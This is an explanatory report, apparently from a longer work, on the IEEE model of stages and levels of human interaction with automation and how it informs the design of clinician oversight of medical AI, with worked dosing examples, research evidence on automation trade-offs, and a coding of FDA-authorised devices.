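# Levels and types of human interaction with automation: the IEEE model and its use in designing clinical AI oversight

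## The 2000 model: four stages and ten levels

The model of types and levels of human interaction with automation helps designers decide which parts of a task a machine should take over from a person, and how completely. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens presented it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), published in a journal of the IEEE, the international engineering society. Their first example is an anaesthesiologist who watches a patient's vital signs and must decide whether to raise the dose of a drug. A machine could collect the readings, work out where the blood pressure is heading, recommend a dose, or turn up the pump.

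Most of the paper's other examples come from cockpits, air traffic control and weapons systems. The same question has since become common in medicine, where software reads retinal photographs, warns of sepsis and drafts letters for physicians to sign, and someone has to decide what the clinician still does. The paper treats the choice as important because automation replaces some human work but also changes what remains, and can add new demands for coordination. An anaesthesiologist who no longer works out the dose must instead judge whether the machine's dose is right.

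### What counts as automation

"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" defines automation as a device or system that accomplishes, partly or fully, a function that a human operator previously carried out or conceivably could carry out. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard uses a narrower definition: a device or system that independently accomplishes a function that a human formerly carried out. Two differences matter for medicine. The 2000 definition includes machines that do only part of a function, so a monitor that sorts readings by urgency is automation. It also includes functions that no human has ever carried out. Software that rereads every inpatient's record every few minutes is automation because a person could conceivably do this, even though no hospital employs a nurse to do it.

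Automation is therefore a matter of degree. Saying that a hospital "has automated" the reading of scans doesn't specify which part of the reading the software does, or what the radiologist can still see, choose and stop.

### The four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four stages, which they call types: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. These match the steps a person goes through, which are taking in information, making sense of it, choosing what to do and doing it. A machine can assist or replace the person at each stage, and each stage has its own continuum from fully manual to fully automatic.

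Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data. At the low end, automation may only point or move a sensor, as when a radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern, or operate one on a schedule, as when a cuff in the operating theatre inflates every five minutes to measure blood pressure. At a moderate level, it organises the incoming data, for example by ranking items by priority or highlighting an abnormal reading in red. At a higher level, it filters the data and shows the operator only the items it has selected.

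Whether automation highlights or filters data affects what a human reviewer can do later. Highlighting leaves the raw data visible, so if the monitor colours the wrong reading, the anaesthesiologist can still see the right one beside it. Filtering may hide the raw data, and if the monitor suppresses a falling oxygen level as unimportant, the anaesthesiologist can't find it on the screen, however carefully they look. Highlighting can still cause problems, because a cue draws attention away from other information. The FAA standard states that cues should be correct, because invalid ones can do significant harm. It also recommends making automated and non-automated cues equally prominent, so that users can look for evidence on both sides before they act.

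Information analysis covers the mental work a person would otherwise do with the data: holding them in memory, comparing them and drawing inferences. A simple form is extrapolation. A cockpit display may project the course of a nearby aircraft, and an anaesthesia monitor could plot predicted blood pressure for the next ten minutes. A higher form is integration, where the machine combines several variables into a single value. Hospital early-warning scores do this with pulse, breathing rate, temperature and other signs. The score saves effort, but two patients with quite different problems may receive the same one.

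Acquisition and analysis together make up information automation. The FAA standard uses the term in much the same way, to include filtering, distributing and transforming data, estimating confidence, and checking data integrity. It also requires the system to indicate when data are missing, unreliable or invalid. In a clinical system, for example, an early-warning score computed without a temperature should look different from a complete one.

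Decision selection is the choice among alternatives, and its automation is decision automation. "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" distinguishes it from analysis on the grounds that a decision needs assumptions about costs and values. A forecast that blood pressure will fall below a given figure in ten minutes can be right or wrong. A recommendation to raise or lower the dose also contains a judgement about how bad it is for a patient to wake during surgery compared with how bad it is for the pressure to drop. That judgement is present whether a programmer wrote it down or it is implicit in a threshold that nobody discussed.

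Action implementation means carrying out the chosen action. Automation at this stage replaces the operator's hand or voice, and its level depends on how much of the execution is manual. The paper's example is a photocopier, which may leave the sorting to the user or may sort, collate and staple by itself. In air traffic control, a controller who has decided to hand an aircraft over to the next sector can do so with one key press. A syringe pump that delivers a dose at a set rate is highly automated at this stage even if a human made every decision about the dose.

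### The ten levels of decision automation

The model's numbered scale for the decision stage comes from a 1978 technical report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, at different degrees of automation. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that extends a person's reach into a distant or dangerous place. Divers were then close to the depths they could safely work at, and no robot could do unfamiliar jobs without supervision. The practical option was for a person to supervise a machine that could work on its own for short periods under restricted conditions. For example, an operator might teach an arm the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, start the sequence with one button, and watch, ready to stop it.

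Such an arrangement needs terms for who does what, and the scale provides them. Parasuraman and colleagues reworded the scale and applied it to the decision stage. The table paraphrases the ten levels, from highest to lowest.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts by itself, ignoring the human | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and reports afterwards only if its own rules call for a report | Learns of the action only when the computer reports it |
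| 8 | Acts, and reports afterwards only on request | Has to know that there is something to ask about |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Learns of every action, after the fact |
| 6 | Announces its choice, and acts when a limited time has run out | Can veto within that time |
| 5 | Suggests one option, and carries it out if the human approves | Approves or withholds approval |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Carries it out, or chooses another |
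| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |

The steps from level 4 to level 7 matter most for clinical oversight because they change the kind of role the human has, for example when an anaesthesiologist is responsible for a drug dose.

At level 4 the screen displays one recommendation, a higher dose. The dose changes only if the anaesthesiologist sets it at the pump. She may set the recommended dose, set a different one or make no change. A careless clinician can copy the figure without thinking, but she must still turn to the pump, read the current rate and enter the new one, and each step gives her a chance to notice a problem. The FAA standard sets the same limit for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, where automation should go no further than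 suggesting a preferred alternative.

Level 5 looks almost the same on the screen, except that the recommendation has a button beneath it that changes the dose when pressed. The human keeps formal authority, since the pump does not change without approval, but no longer sets the dose in a separate manual step. Approving takes the same single movement whether the recommendation is sound or absurd.

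Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. At level 5, the computer acts only with approval, so if an anaesthesiologist is busy with the airway and doesn't look at the screen, the dose stays the same. At level 6, the screen announces the new dose and starts a countdown, hypothetically thirty seconds, after which the pump changes unless the anaesthesiologist has vetoed it. The protection a veto gives therefore depends on the length of the window and on whether the person is free to use it. In the 1978 wording of this level, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop it, while the 2000 version specifies only a restricted time. Two level 6 systems can thus differ enormously, and a two-second window in a crowded emergency department would be too short to use in practice.

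At level 7 the pump makes the change first and then notifies the clinician, who can respond to the change but no longer prevent it. How serious this is depends on the action. A wrongly assigned appointment can go back to its old slot the next morning, but a drug already in the bloodstream stays there until the body clears it, and the anaesthesiologist can only treat its effects.

Above level 7, the computer no longer always informs the human of what it has done. At level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and she needs a reason to ask. At level 9 it informs her only if its own rules call for it. The FAA standard calls automation with poor feedback "silent" and warns that its behaviour may surprise users and that coordination may fail. The same standard rewords the ten levels, and its top level is a system that acts autonomously without human intervention. This is milder than the 2000 version,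 in which the computer ignores the human and would carry on even if somebody intervened. The FAA wording also covers a system that runs without intervention only because nobody has chosen to intervene.

### A profile of four levels

A single system can automate the four stages at different levels. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate this with THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, in which information gathering, analysis and decision selection are highly automated while a human keeps complete control over execution. Calling this system "highly automated" would be accurate for three stages but badly misleading about the fourth. A description therefore has to give a profile of four values, one for each stage.

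Two programs for the electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity, illustrate the same point in a clinic. The first removes noise from the electrode signal, measures the heart rate and the standard intervals, such as the time the electrical impulse takes to pass from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones, and prints them above the trace. The second reports a finding of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. The coding in the next table is this report's own application of the model, and it assumes that the clinician can see the full trace in both cases.

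| Stage | Program that measures intervals | Program that announces atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: records and cleans the signal | High: records and cleans the signal |
| Information analysis | Moderate: computes rate and intervals | High: combines features of the rhythm into one finding |
| Decision selection (the diagnosis) | Level 1: proposes no diagnosis | Level 4: proposes one diagnosis |
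| Action implementation | Manual | Manual |

The two programs may run on the same machine with the same electrodes, but a physician who is shown the intervals has to recognise the arrhythmia herself, while one who is shown the announcement has to decide whether to believe it.

Programs that announce a label are common in research and on the market. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a systematic review of 108 studies with evidence up to May 2026, found that atrial fibrillation was among the most frequent targets. In 58 of the studies, the main method was deep learning or another neural network, used particularly to detect arrhythmias. Such a network can go from the trace to the label without printing any intermediate measurements, so a physician who doubts the label can check it against the raw trace but cannot check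 the steps in between. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review of the wider field, gives a commercial example, AliveCor's KardiaBand, which uses machine learning to recognise atrial fibrillation from an ECG.

The table treats "atrial fibrillation" as a decision, which is open to dispute. If the decision is which diagnosis to record, the program has proposed an answer, and level 4 fits. If the decision is whether to prescribe a blood thinner, the finding is only an input, so the program belongs under information analysis and its decision level is 1. Both codings are defensible, but quoting a level without naming the decision it refers to is not, because a vendor could then present the same product as a modest analytic aid or as a diagnostic system, whichever suited the occasion.

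The level also depends on how a hospital connects the program, even when the algorithm is the same. Suppose a hospital writes the announced diagnosis into the patient's record. If the entry appears only after a cardiologist confirms it, the decision to record the diagnosis is at level 5. If it appears after an hour unless a cardiologist objects, the level is 6, and if it appears at once with a notice to the cardiologist, the level is 7. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a trial with 1,001 outpatients that used an AliveCor monitor for screening. People aged 65 and over at high risk of stroke made a single-lead recording twice a week, which was analysed remotely. Over twelve months, this found considerably more atrial fibrillation than routine monitoring did. The trial tested the device, schedule and remote analysis together, so its result isn't evidence for a wristband that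 announces a diagnosis to its wearer with nobody else involved.

The announcing program also makes the costs and values inside a decision visible. It has to turn a graded signal into a yes or a no, and somebody has to choose the threshold. Two measures describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves unflagged.

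In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have atrial fibrillation. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the program flags 90 of them, misses 10, and raises 45 false alarms among the other 900 people. A lower threshold might raise the sensitivity to 97% and reduce the specificity to 85%. The program would then miss only 3 people but raise 135 false alarms. Whoever chooses between these settings weighs missed arrhythmias against unnecessary work-ups before any physician sees a trace.

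### Levels that change during use

A system's profile can change while it is running. In adaptive automation, the level, and perhaps even the stage at which the machine helps, depends on the situation. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control system that raises its level of automation when the controller's workload passes a set threshold. Similarly, an anaesthesia system might stay at level 4 during a quiet operation and move to level 6 for certain adjustments when heavy bleeding keeps the anaesthesiologist's hands busy.

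According to the FAA standard, adaptive automation may keep users in active control and so prevent the losses that come with long passive monitoring, including fading manual skill and a weaker grasp of the situation. The standard's evidence comes from the laboratory, where short periods of automation, such as ten-minute cycles of manual and automatic control, did not lower performance. These conditions are quite different from a night shift, so the evidence supports the idea more than any particular design.

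Someone or something also has to trigger the change. Users prefer to be in control, and the standard advises against switching unexpectedly or when the user may not want help. But a tired or overloaded person may be slow to notice that they need help, and when workload rises quickly, the system may have to make the switch itself. One trigger the standard proposes is the amount of information the user is ignoring. The automation intervenes when this amount passes a critical threshold, which varies with the task.

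Another approach is to measure the person directly. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history that Parasuraman and Wickens co-wrote, covers the origins of adaptive automation and methods for classifying the operator's functional state, which means estimating from measurements how fit someone is to continue the task at that moment. Whatever the trigger, each switch changes who is responsible for what. Under the FAA standard, the system should therefore make clear whether the user or the computer is supposed to perform a particular task at a given time. In the case of the bleeding patient, an anaesthesiologist who believes the system is still at level 4 will mistake an announcement for a suggestion and let the countdown run out.

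Adaptive automation in this sense happens during operation, within minutes or seconds. A hospital or regulator that lets a program act with less review after six months of good performance also changes the program's level of automation, but this is a design decision, made with time to weigh evidence and arguments.

### Limits the authors admit

The four stages are based on a simple model of human information processing, which Parasuraman and colleagues concede is almost certainly a gross simplification. In most tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time. They may also form cycles in which perception guides action and the action changes what is perceived next. An anaesthesiologist, for example, often adjusts a dose slightly, partly to see how the patient responds, so it would be artificial to classify the adjustment as either action or information acquisition. Parasuraman and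 colleagues defend the model on practical grounds, since they wanted a structure that helps designers and did not mean to settle how the mind is built. This seems fair for a design tool, but it gives a coder no rule for work that doesn't separate into stages, as the earlier dispute over the ECG finding showed.

The model is also limited by its numbering. Only the decision stage has a scale from 1 to 10. The paper describes acquisition, analysis and action as continuums with examples along them, so "moderate" or "high" in the ECG table is a judgement that another coder might make differently. The ten decision levels give only an order, because the steps between them have no common unit. Moving from level 2 to 3 shortens the list of options, while moving from 5 to 6 lets the system act unless the human vetoes in time, instead of waiting for approval. It is therefore not valid to average the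 four values of a profile or to call a system at level 8 twice as automated as one at level 4.

The scale also combines two of the model's stages. From level 5 upwards, each description includes execution, which the model otherwise assigns to action implementation, so a high decision level partly fixes the level of the next stage. A system that selects one course of action with great sophistication but waits for a human to carry it out, as THAAD does in the 2000 paper, is no higher than level 4 by the scale's wording.

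A designer needs more than the level descriptions to choose between level 4 and level 6 for the anaesthesiologist's pump. The choice depends first on how each level affects human performance, and then on the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

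## How the model picks a level, and the evidence behind it

The 2000 model gives designers a sequence of questions for choosing a level, not a formula, and Parasuraman and colleagues offer it as guidance that leaves room for trade-offs. The designer proposes a level for one of the four stages, then asks how it would affect the workload, situation awareness (current grasp of what is happening), complacency and skill loss of the person working with the machine. After using these primary criteria to set an initial level, she may lower or raise it based on secondary criteria, chiefly the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. She then repeats the process for the next stage. The result for each stage is an upper bound, and she can choose a lower level.

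### One pass through the loop

A hypothetical company is building a system to monitor an anaesthetised patient's blood pressure and manage the dose of a drug. Its designer begins with information acquisition and proposes a high level of automation, at which the software collects every signal and removes readings that look like interference. The anaesthesiologist would then spend much less time watching the screen. But electrical surgical instruments disturb monitor signals in ways that can resemble a real change in the patient, so the filter will sometimes remove a true reading. The designer therefore keeps the automatic collection but has the software mark suspect readings instead of deleting them.

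For information analysis, she proposes a ten-minute forecast of blood pressure. She keeps this level of automation because the anaesthesiologist can compare each forecast with the pressure that follows and learn how much to trust it, provided the measured values stay on the screen.

At the decision stage, the designer first proposes level 6, at which the system gives its chosen dose unless the anaesthesiologist vetoes it within thirty seconds. This would reduce workload further, but the other three criteria count against it. An anaesthesiologist who no longer chooses doses will be less sure what the patient is receiving, will check less carefully after many sensible announcements, and will in time get worse at choosing doses herself. A wrong dose can also injure the patient before anyone corrects it. So the designer goes down to level 4, at which the system suggests a single dose. For action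 implementation, the pump delivers the drug at a steady rate by itself, but the anaesthesiologist has to enter that rate.

A choice at one stage can force the designer to revisit an earlier one. If the company insisted on level 6, the designer would have to reconsider the display, because thirty seconds is long enough to judge a dose only if the readings behind it are already in view.

### Four effects on the person

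People usually buy automation to reduce their workload, and a good system does. But Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation can add to workload if it is hard to start or needs a lot of data entry. A dosing system that asks for weight, age, kidney function and drug concentration just as the patient is losing consciousness takes up attention at the worst moment, and saves time later, during the quiet part of the operation.

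Automation reduces situation awareness because people keep track of their own changes better than changes made by another person or a machine. An anaesthesiologist who has raised a dose twice in twenty minutes knows that this patient needs more drug than expected. If the pump raised the dose, she has to find the same facts on the screen and see why they matter.

People become complacent about a machine only if it is usually right. They stay alert when it errs every fifth time, but when it errs once in several hundred cases, they learn that checking almost never finds a mistake. The danger is greater when other tasks compete for their attention, as they nearly always do in an operating theatre. Researchers have found automation bias, a closely related problem, in radiologists reading mammograms and in physicians using language models.

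Skill fades more slowly, over months of disuse, and the person may not notice until the day the machine is unavailable.

A high level of automation lowers a hospital's workload from the first day, but poor awareness, lax monitoring and weakened skills mostly show when the machine fails. A trial month without a failure will therefore make that level look better than it is.

### Reliability, trust and the cost of errors

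The secondary criteria concern the machine and its setting. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000), which uses the same four primary criteria, lists reliability, the risks attached to decisions and actions, and how easily the system fits with others. A level that is acceptable for a reliable machine can be wrong for an unreliable one. People stop trusting automation that often errs, and then ignore it even when it is right. A reliability figure also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. A blood-pressure forecast that works well in healthy adults having planned surgery may do much worse in an elderly patient with a severe infection.

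The 2000 paper reports no measurements of trust at different levels of automation, and it discusses trust mainly in connection with reliability. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) wrongly credits it with an inverted-U relationship, in which trust is highest at moderate levels of automation and lower on either side. Designers who want to argue that clinicians trust moderate automation most will need other evidence.

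Designers have to consider the harm an error could do separately from how often errors occur, because an error rate that is tolerable for appointments may be far too high for drug doses.

### The recommended upper bounds

Parasuraman and colleagues arrive at the following recommendations, using air traffic control as their main worked example.

| Stage | Recommended upper bound | Condition |
|---|---|---|
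| Information acquisition and analysis | High | The system is reliable and the human can still see the raw data |
| Decision selection, low risk | High | An error does little harm |
| Decision selection, high risk | Level 4: the machine suggests one option | The human chooses and acts |
| Action implementation | Less than full automation when a high-risk decision is already highly automated | A deliberate human act remains before execution |

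The last row describes error trapping. If a machine has in effect made the decision, a person's last chance to catch a mistake is just before execution, and automating execution too removes that chance. The recommendation fits awkwardly with the ten-level scale, whose upper levels already include execution. It makes sense if "highly automated" refers to how much of the choosing the machine does, regardless of the system's level on the scale.

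The paper accepts high decision automation in three situations:

- **The risk is low.** A system that reorders gloves when the stock runs down can decide and act without asking anyone.
- **A human could not respond in time.** The paper's example is a nuclear reactor that lowers its control rods automatically when it detects certain serious faults. In medicine, an implanted defibrillator gives a shock within seconds of detecting a lethal heart rhythm, and no cardiologist could review that decision first.
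- **Nobody will ever have to take over.** Lifts are the standard case. Passengers don't need to stay in practice at stopping a lift by hand, so lost skill and poor awareness cost nothing.

If a human is supposed to take over in an emergency, the third exception does not apply, and Parasuraman and colleagues say the designer must show that the system will not cause complacency or loss of awareness and skill. This is the case in most of anaesthesia. A hospital that relies on the anaesthesiologist to rescue the patient when the pump fails cannot choose a level of automation that assumes she will never be needed.

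### What a one-click approval can cost

Error trapping is easier to judge with numbers, and all of those in this example are illustrative. Suppose the dosing system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. The number of errors that reach patients is

recommendations × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

If the machine recommends 10 wrong doses and anaesthesiologists catch 80% of them while entering each dose at the pump, 2 reach patients. If the hospital then adds a button that applies the recommended dose with one click, and the share caught drops to 50%, then 5 wrong doses reach patients, even though the machine is as accurate as before and a qualified person still approves every dose.

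| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Dose entered by hand | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| One-click approval | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| One-click approval, better machine | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| One-click approval, better machine, less careful review | 4 | 25% | 3 |

To return to 2 errors reaching patients while keeping the button, the company would have to cut wrong recommendations from 10 to 4. Even that may not be enough, because reviewers tend to relax as a machine improves. If they catch only a quarter of the 4 remaining errors, 3 reach patients, more than with the older machine and manual entry.

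The button does save time. If typing a dose takes 15 seconds longer than clicking, manual entry adds about four hours of work over 1,000 doses and prevents three errors, or roughly 80 minutes per error prevented. That time is worth spending if the error could stop a patient's heart, but hard to justify if it would cause a few minutes of harmless drowsiness, so the seriousness of an error matters here as well.

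An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors get through. Entering the dose by hand does little to expose a mistake that began with readings the software filtered out of the display, so clinicians also need access to the raw data to catch such errors.

Research in simulated flight gives some support for leaving the final action to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots worked manually, with full automation, or with partial automation, where the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking error was significantly higher with manual work than with either form of automation. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial than under full automation, and the study recommends that they keep control of the final release. The faster responses suggest that pilots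 were still engaged, but they don't show that pilots would notice a wrongly identified target.

Having a person carry out the action is also no safeguard if that person cannot refuse. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) drew on a large survey of German workers that included questions about technologies that give workers instructions. A substantial part of the automation was at the decision level, while people carried out the actions. This resembles the recommended arrangement, but a worker who has to follow the machine's instruction cannot stop its errors. Neither can a nurse whose hospital treats every departure from the recommended dose as a breach of protocol.

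### Showing the situation or recommending an answer

A 1990 study by Crocoll and Coury provided early experimental support for preferring information automation to decision automation. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. A decision aid gave one group status information about the aircraft, another a recommendation, and a third both. The kind of help made little difference when the aid was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, performance fell least among those who had received only status information.

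A plausible reason is that a person given status information still has to work out the answer, and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit. A recommendation lets her skip that work. In the clinic, status information would be a screen that shows falling blood pressure with its likely causes, while a recommendation would be a screen that shows a dose.

The finding supports the model's general direction but raises a concern about its upper limit for high-risk decisions, which is level 4. The aid that did more damage when wrong offered a recommendation, which is roughly level 4. On this evidence, level 4 is safer than levels at which the machine also acts, but it carries a risk that levels 1 and 2 avoid. The study tested only students, on a single task in a laboratory.

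### Eighteen experiments pooled

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later published a meta-analysis (2014) to test whether the pattern holds more widely, which they describe and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a system automates a later stage, reaches a higher level within a stage, or does both. They tested the prediction that more automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails. This is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

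Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so the analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by outcome, with outcomes tied where the difference was not statistically significant. Kendall's tau then measured how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite to +1 for identical. For example, if an experiment had three degrees of automation and only the highest gave significantly better performance, its tau would be 0.82.

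| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The benefit of automation in routine operation is clear, but the harms are less so. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Ranks also discard the size of an effect, so a trivial but statistically significant difference counts as much as a very large one. The analysis can show that performance after a breakdown tends to worsen with more automation, but not by how much.

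"Manual performance after it broke down" means that the automation stopped completely and the operator had to do the task alone, as when a dosing system goes blank mid-operation. A system that keeps running but recommends a wrong dose is a different and probably more common worry in medicine. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, so evidence on that error is in the last row of the table, mixed with questionnaires and other tests of awareness.

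The most direct evidence on the four stages comes from six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. This would place the critical boundary between the second and third stages, where the model's recommendations also become more cautious. The −0.90 figure is weakly supported because, judging by the values for the individual studies, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin research group ran both. The comparison was also made after the main results were known.

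The boundary is again lower than the model's own limit. A machine that suggests one option already supports the choice of action, so the pooled data give no reason to think that level 4 is on the safe side of the boundary. They also weaken the case for the common advice to aim for a medium degree of automation, because the analysis found no point up to which more automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

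### Trained operators in a nuclear control room

Students who have practised a task for an hour may not behave like professionals who have done it for years. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, noted that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One tested military personnel outside their own field, another gave active-duty personnel a futuristic task, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation was associated with worse routine performance in one of these four experiments, better performance in another, and no difference in the other two. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

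The experiment with airline pilots is a bigger problem for the critics than that count suggests. Sarter and Schroeder found that an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft improved pilots' performance when its advice was right and harmed it when the advice was wrong. The critics' table lists only the benefit, because the meta-analysis had no separate category for wrong advice.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room. A computerised system helped them in one manual condition and three with increasing automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

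Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. Their main objection was that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself, whereas in the simulator a valve in the plant stuck open while the computerised procedures kept working correctly. A comparable case in the operating theatre is a patient who suddenly bleeds while the dosing system works properly, rather than a dosing system that recommends the wrong dose. We would expect a good aid to help when the patient bleeds, so we can learn little from the result about what happens when the aid is wrong.

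They also disputed the measure of awareness, which was based on the crews' judgments of how important various plant parameters were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and general knowledge of the plant could improve the score. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, it might also have missed a real effect on performance during failures. The operators' ratings of how far the automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

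The reply is persuasive on the failed valve and the missing routine measure, but the meta-analysis still relies mainly on data from students, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the effect's relevance to complex workplaces remains open. In a decisive experiment, researchers would give experienced professionals an aid that occasionally errs, vary how much it decides, and ask them during the task for the current state of the system. A null result would count as evidence of safety only if the study included enough crews or used a statistical method that measures support for the absence of an effect.

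The critics also question whether levels help designers at all. They cite several airlines that based policies on fixed levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management in ways that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody answered yes when a speaker asked whether the concept was useful. Jamieson and Skraaning take such cases as evidence that the concepts are faulty, and they would rather build prototypes and test them in realistic work than refine the scale. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could be more useful in design. The airline example is stronger evidence against a single scale for a whole system than against the 2000 model, which already rates each stage separately.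 But a cockpit or hospital ward with many devices would need a profile for every combination in use, and the experiments don't predict how such combinations behave.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show professional skill fading, but a recent medical study may have detected it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid at the end of 2021. The aid marks suspected polyps on the video while the physician inspects the bowel. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

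The study covered only colonoscopies done without the aid, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The physicians found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later period. Each of the 19 physicians had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

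This was an observational before-and-after comparison without a control group of physicians who never used the aid over the same months, so other changes during that time may have affected the result. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the physicians may have been more hurried or tired. The patients examined without AI may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, and physicians who had grown used to the coloured markers may instead have searched less actively without them. Such a change of habit might reverse quickly, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

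Either explanation would matter for the model, because the polyp detector is information automation. It highlights part of the picture, leaves the raw video visible and lets the physician decide what to remove, so it meets the 2000 paper's conditions for recommending a high level of automation. If physicians nevertheless find fewer adenomas without the detector than they did before they started using it, a designer has to apply the skill criterion to the first two stages as strictly as to the third. A stronger test would randomly assign physicians to work with or without the detector for several months, compare both groups on examinations without it, and repeat the comparison after a period of unaided practice.

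## Sorting 49 FDA-authorised devices by stage and autonomy

Not everyone would code the Polish polyp detector as information automation. The software marks a spot on the video only when its output for that spot passes a threshold, which looks a lot like deciding that a polyp is there. Lyell, Coiera, Chen and colleagues (2021) would probably have coded it as decision selection. *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, their paper, applied the four stages to 49 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by February 2020. Its counts are useful, but they depend heavily on the coding rules.

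### Choosing and coding the devices

Lyell and colleagues could not search the FDA's databases for machine learning, so they looked for candidates on the internet. A device qualified if it had FDA approval, used machine learning, was intended for clinicians and supported a clinical task or decision. The search produced 137 candidates and 130 approval documents, of which 59 met the criteria. Six devices had two approvals and two had three, leaving 49 separate devices.

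Two of the researchers then read what the FDA had published about each device, including its indications for use, the official statement of what the device is for and how clinicians may use it. They independently gave each device one stage and one autonomy class, then settled disagreements by consensus. If a device automated several stages, they recorded only the highest. An ECG program that cleans the signal, measures the intervals and reports atrial fibrillation therefore counts once, under decision selection.

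| Highest stage automated | Devices | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 4 | A CT, MRI or PET image with less noise |
| Information analysis | 14 | A measurement, such as the volume of a brain structure |
| Decision selection | 29 | A flag, a finding, a mark on an image or a grade |
| Action implementation | 2 | Automatic control of imaging equipment |

Most of the devices (42) worked on images. Thirty-five helped with diagnosis, ten with triage (sorting cases by urgency), and only one recommended changes to treatment.

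Farah Magrabi, one of the two coders, later sorted the same devices by output in *AI technologies and their application in health care settings* (2022): 13 quantify something, 10 send triage notifications, 6 report a finding for the whole case, 6 mark features of disease, 5 assign a clinical grade, 4 enhance images, 2 code features automatically, 2 control equipment and 1 recommends treatment. In practice, a device's stage followed almost entirely from the kind of output it produces. The quantifying and feature-coding devices total 15, against 14 under information analysis. Those that send triage notifications, report findings, mark features, assign grades or recommend treatment total 28, against 29 under decision selection.

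### Three classes of autonomy

The autonomy class describes how the device and the clinician divide the task:

- **Assistive (23 devices).** The clinician's work overlaps with the device's, because she has to confirm or approve the output and makes the decision herself.
- **Autonomous information (12 devices).** The device supplies information that the clinician can use without redoing the work behind it.
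- **Autonomous decision (14 devices).** The device supplies the decision for the task, and the clinician or the device itself can act on it.

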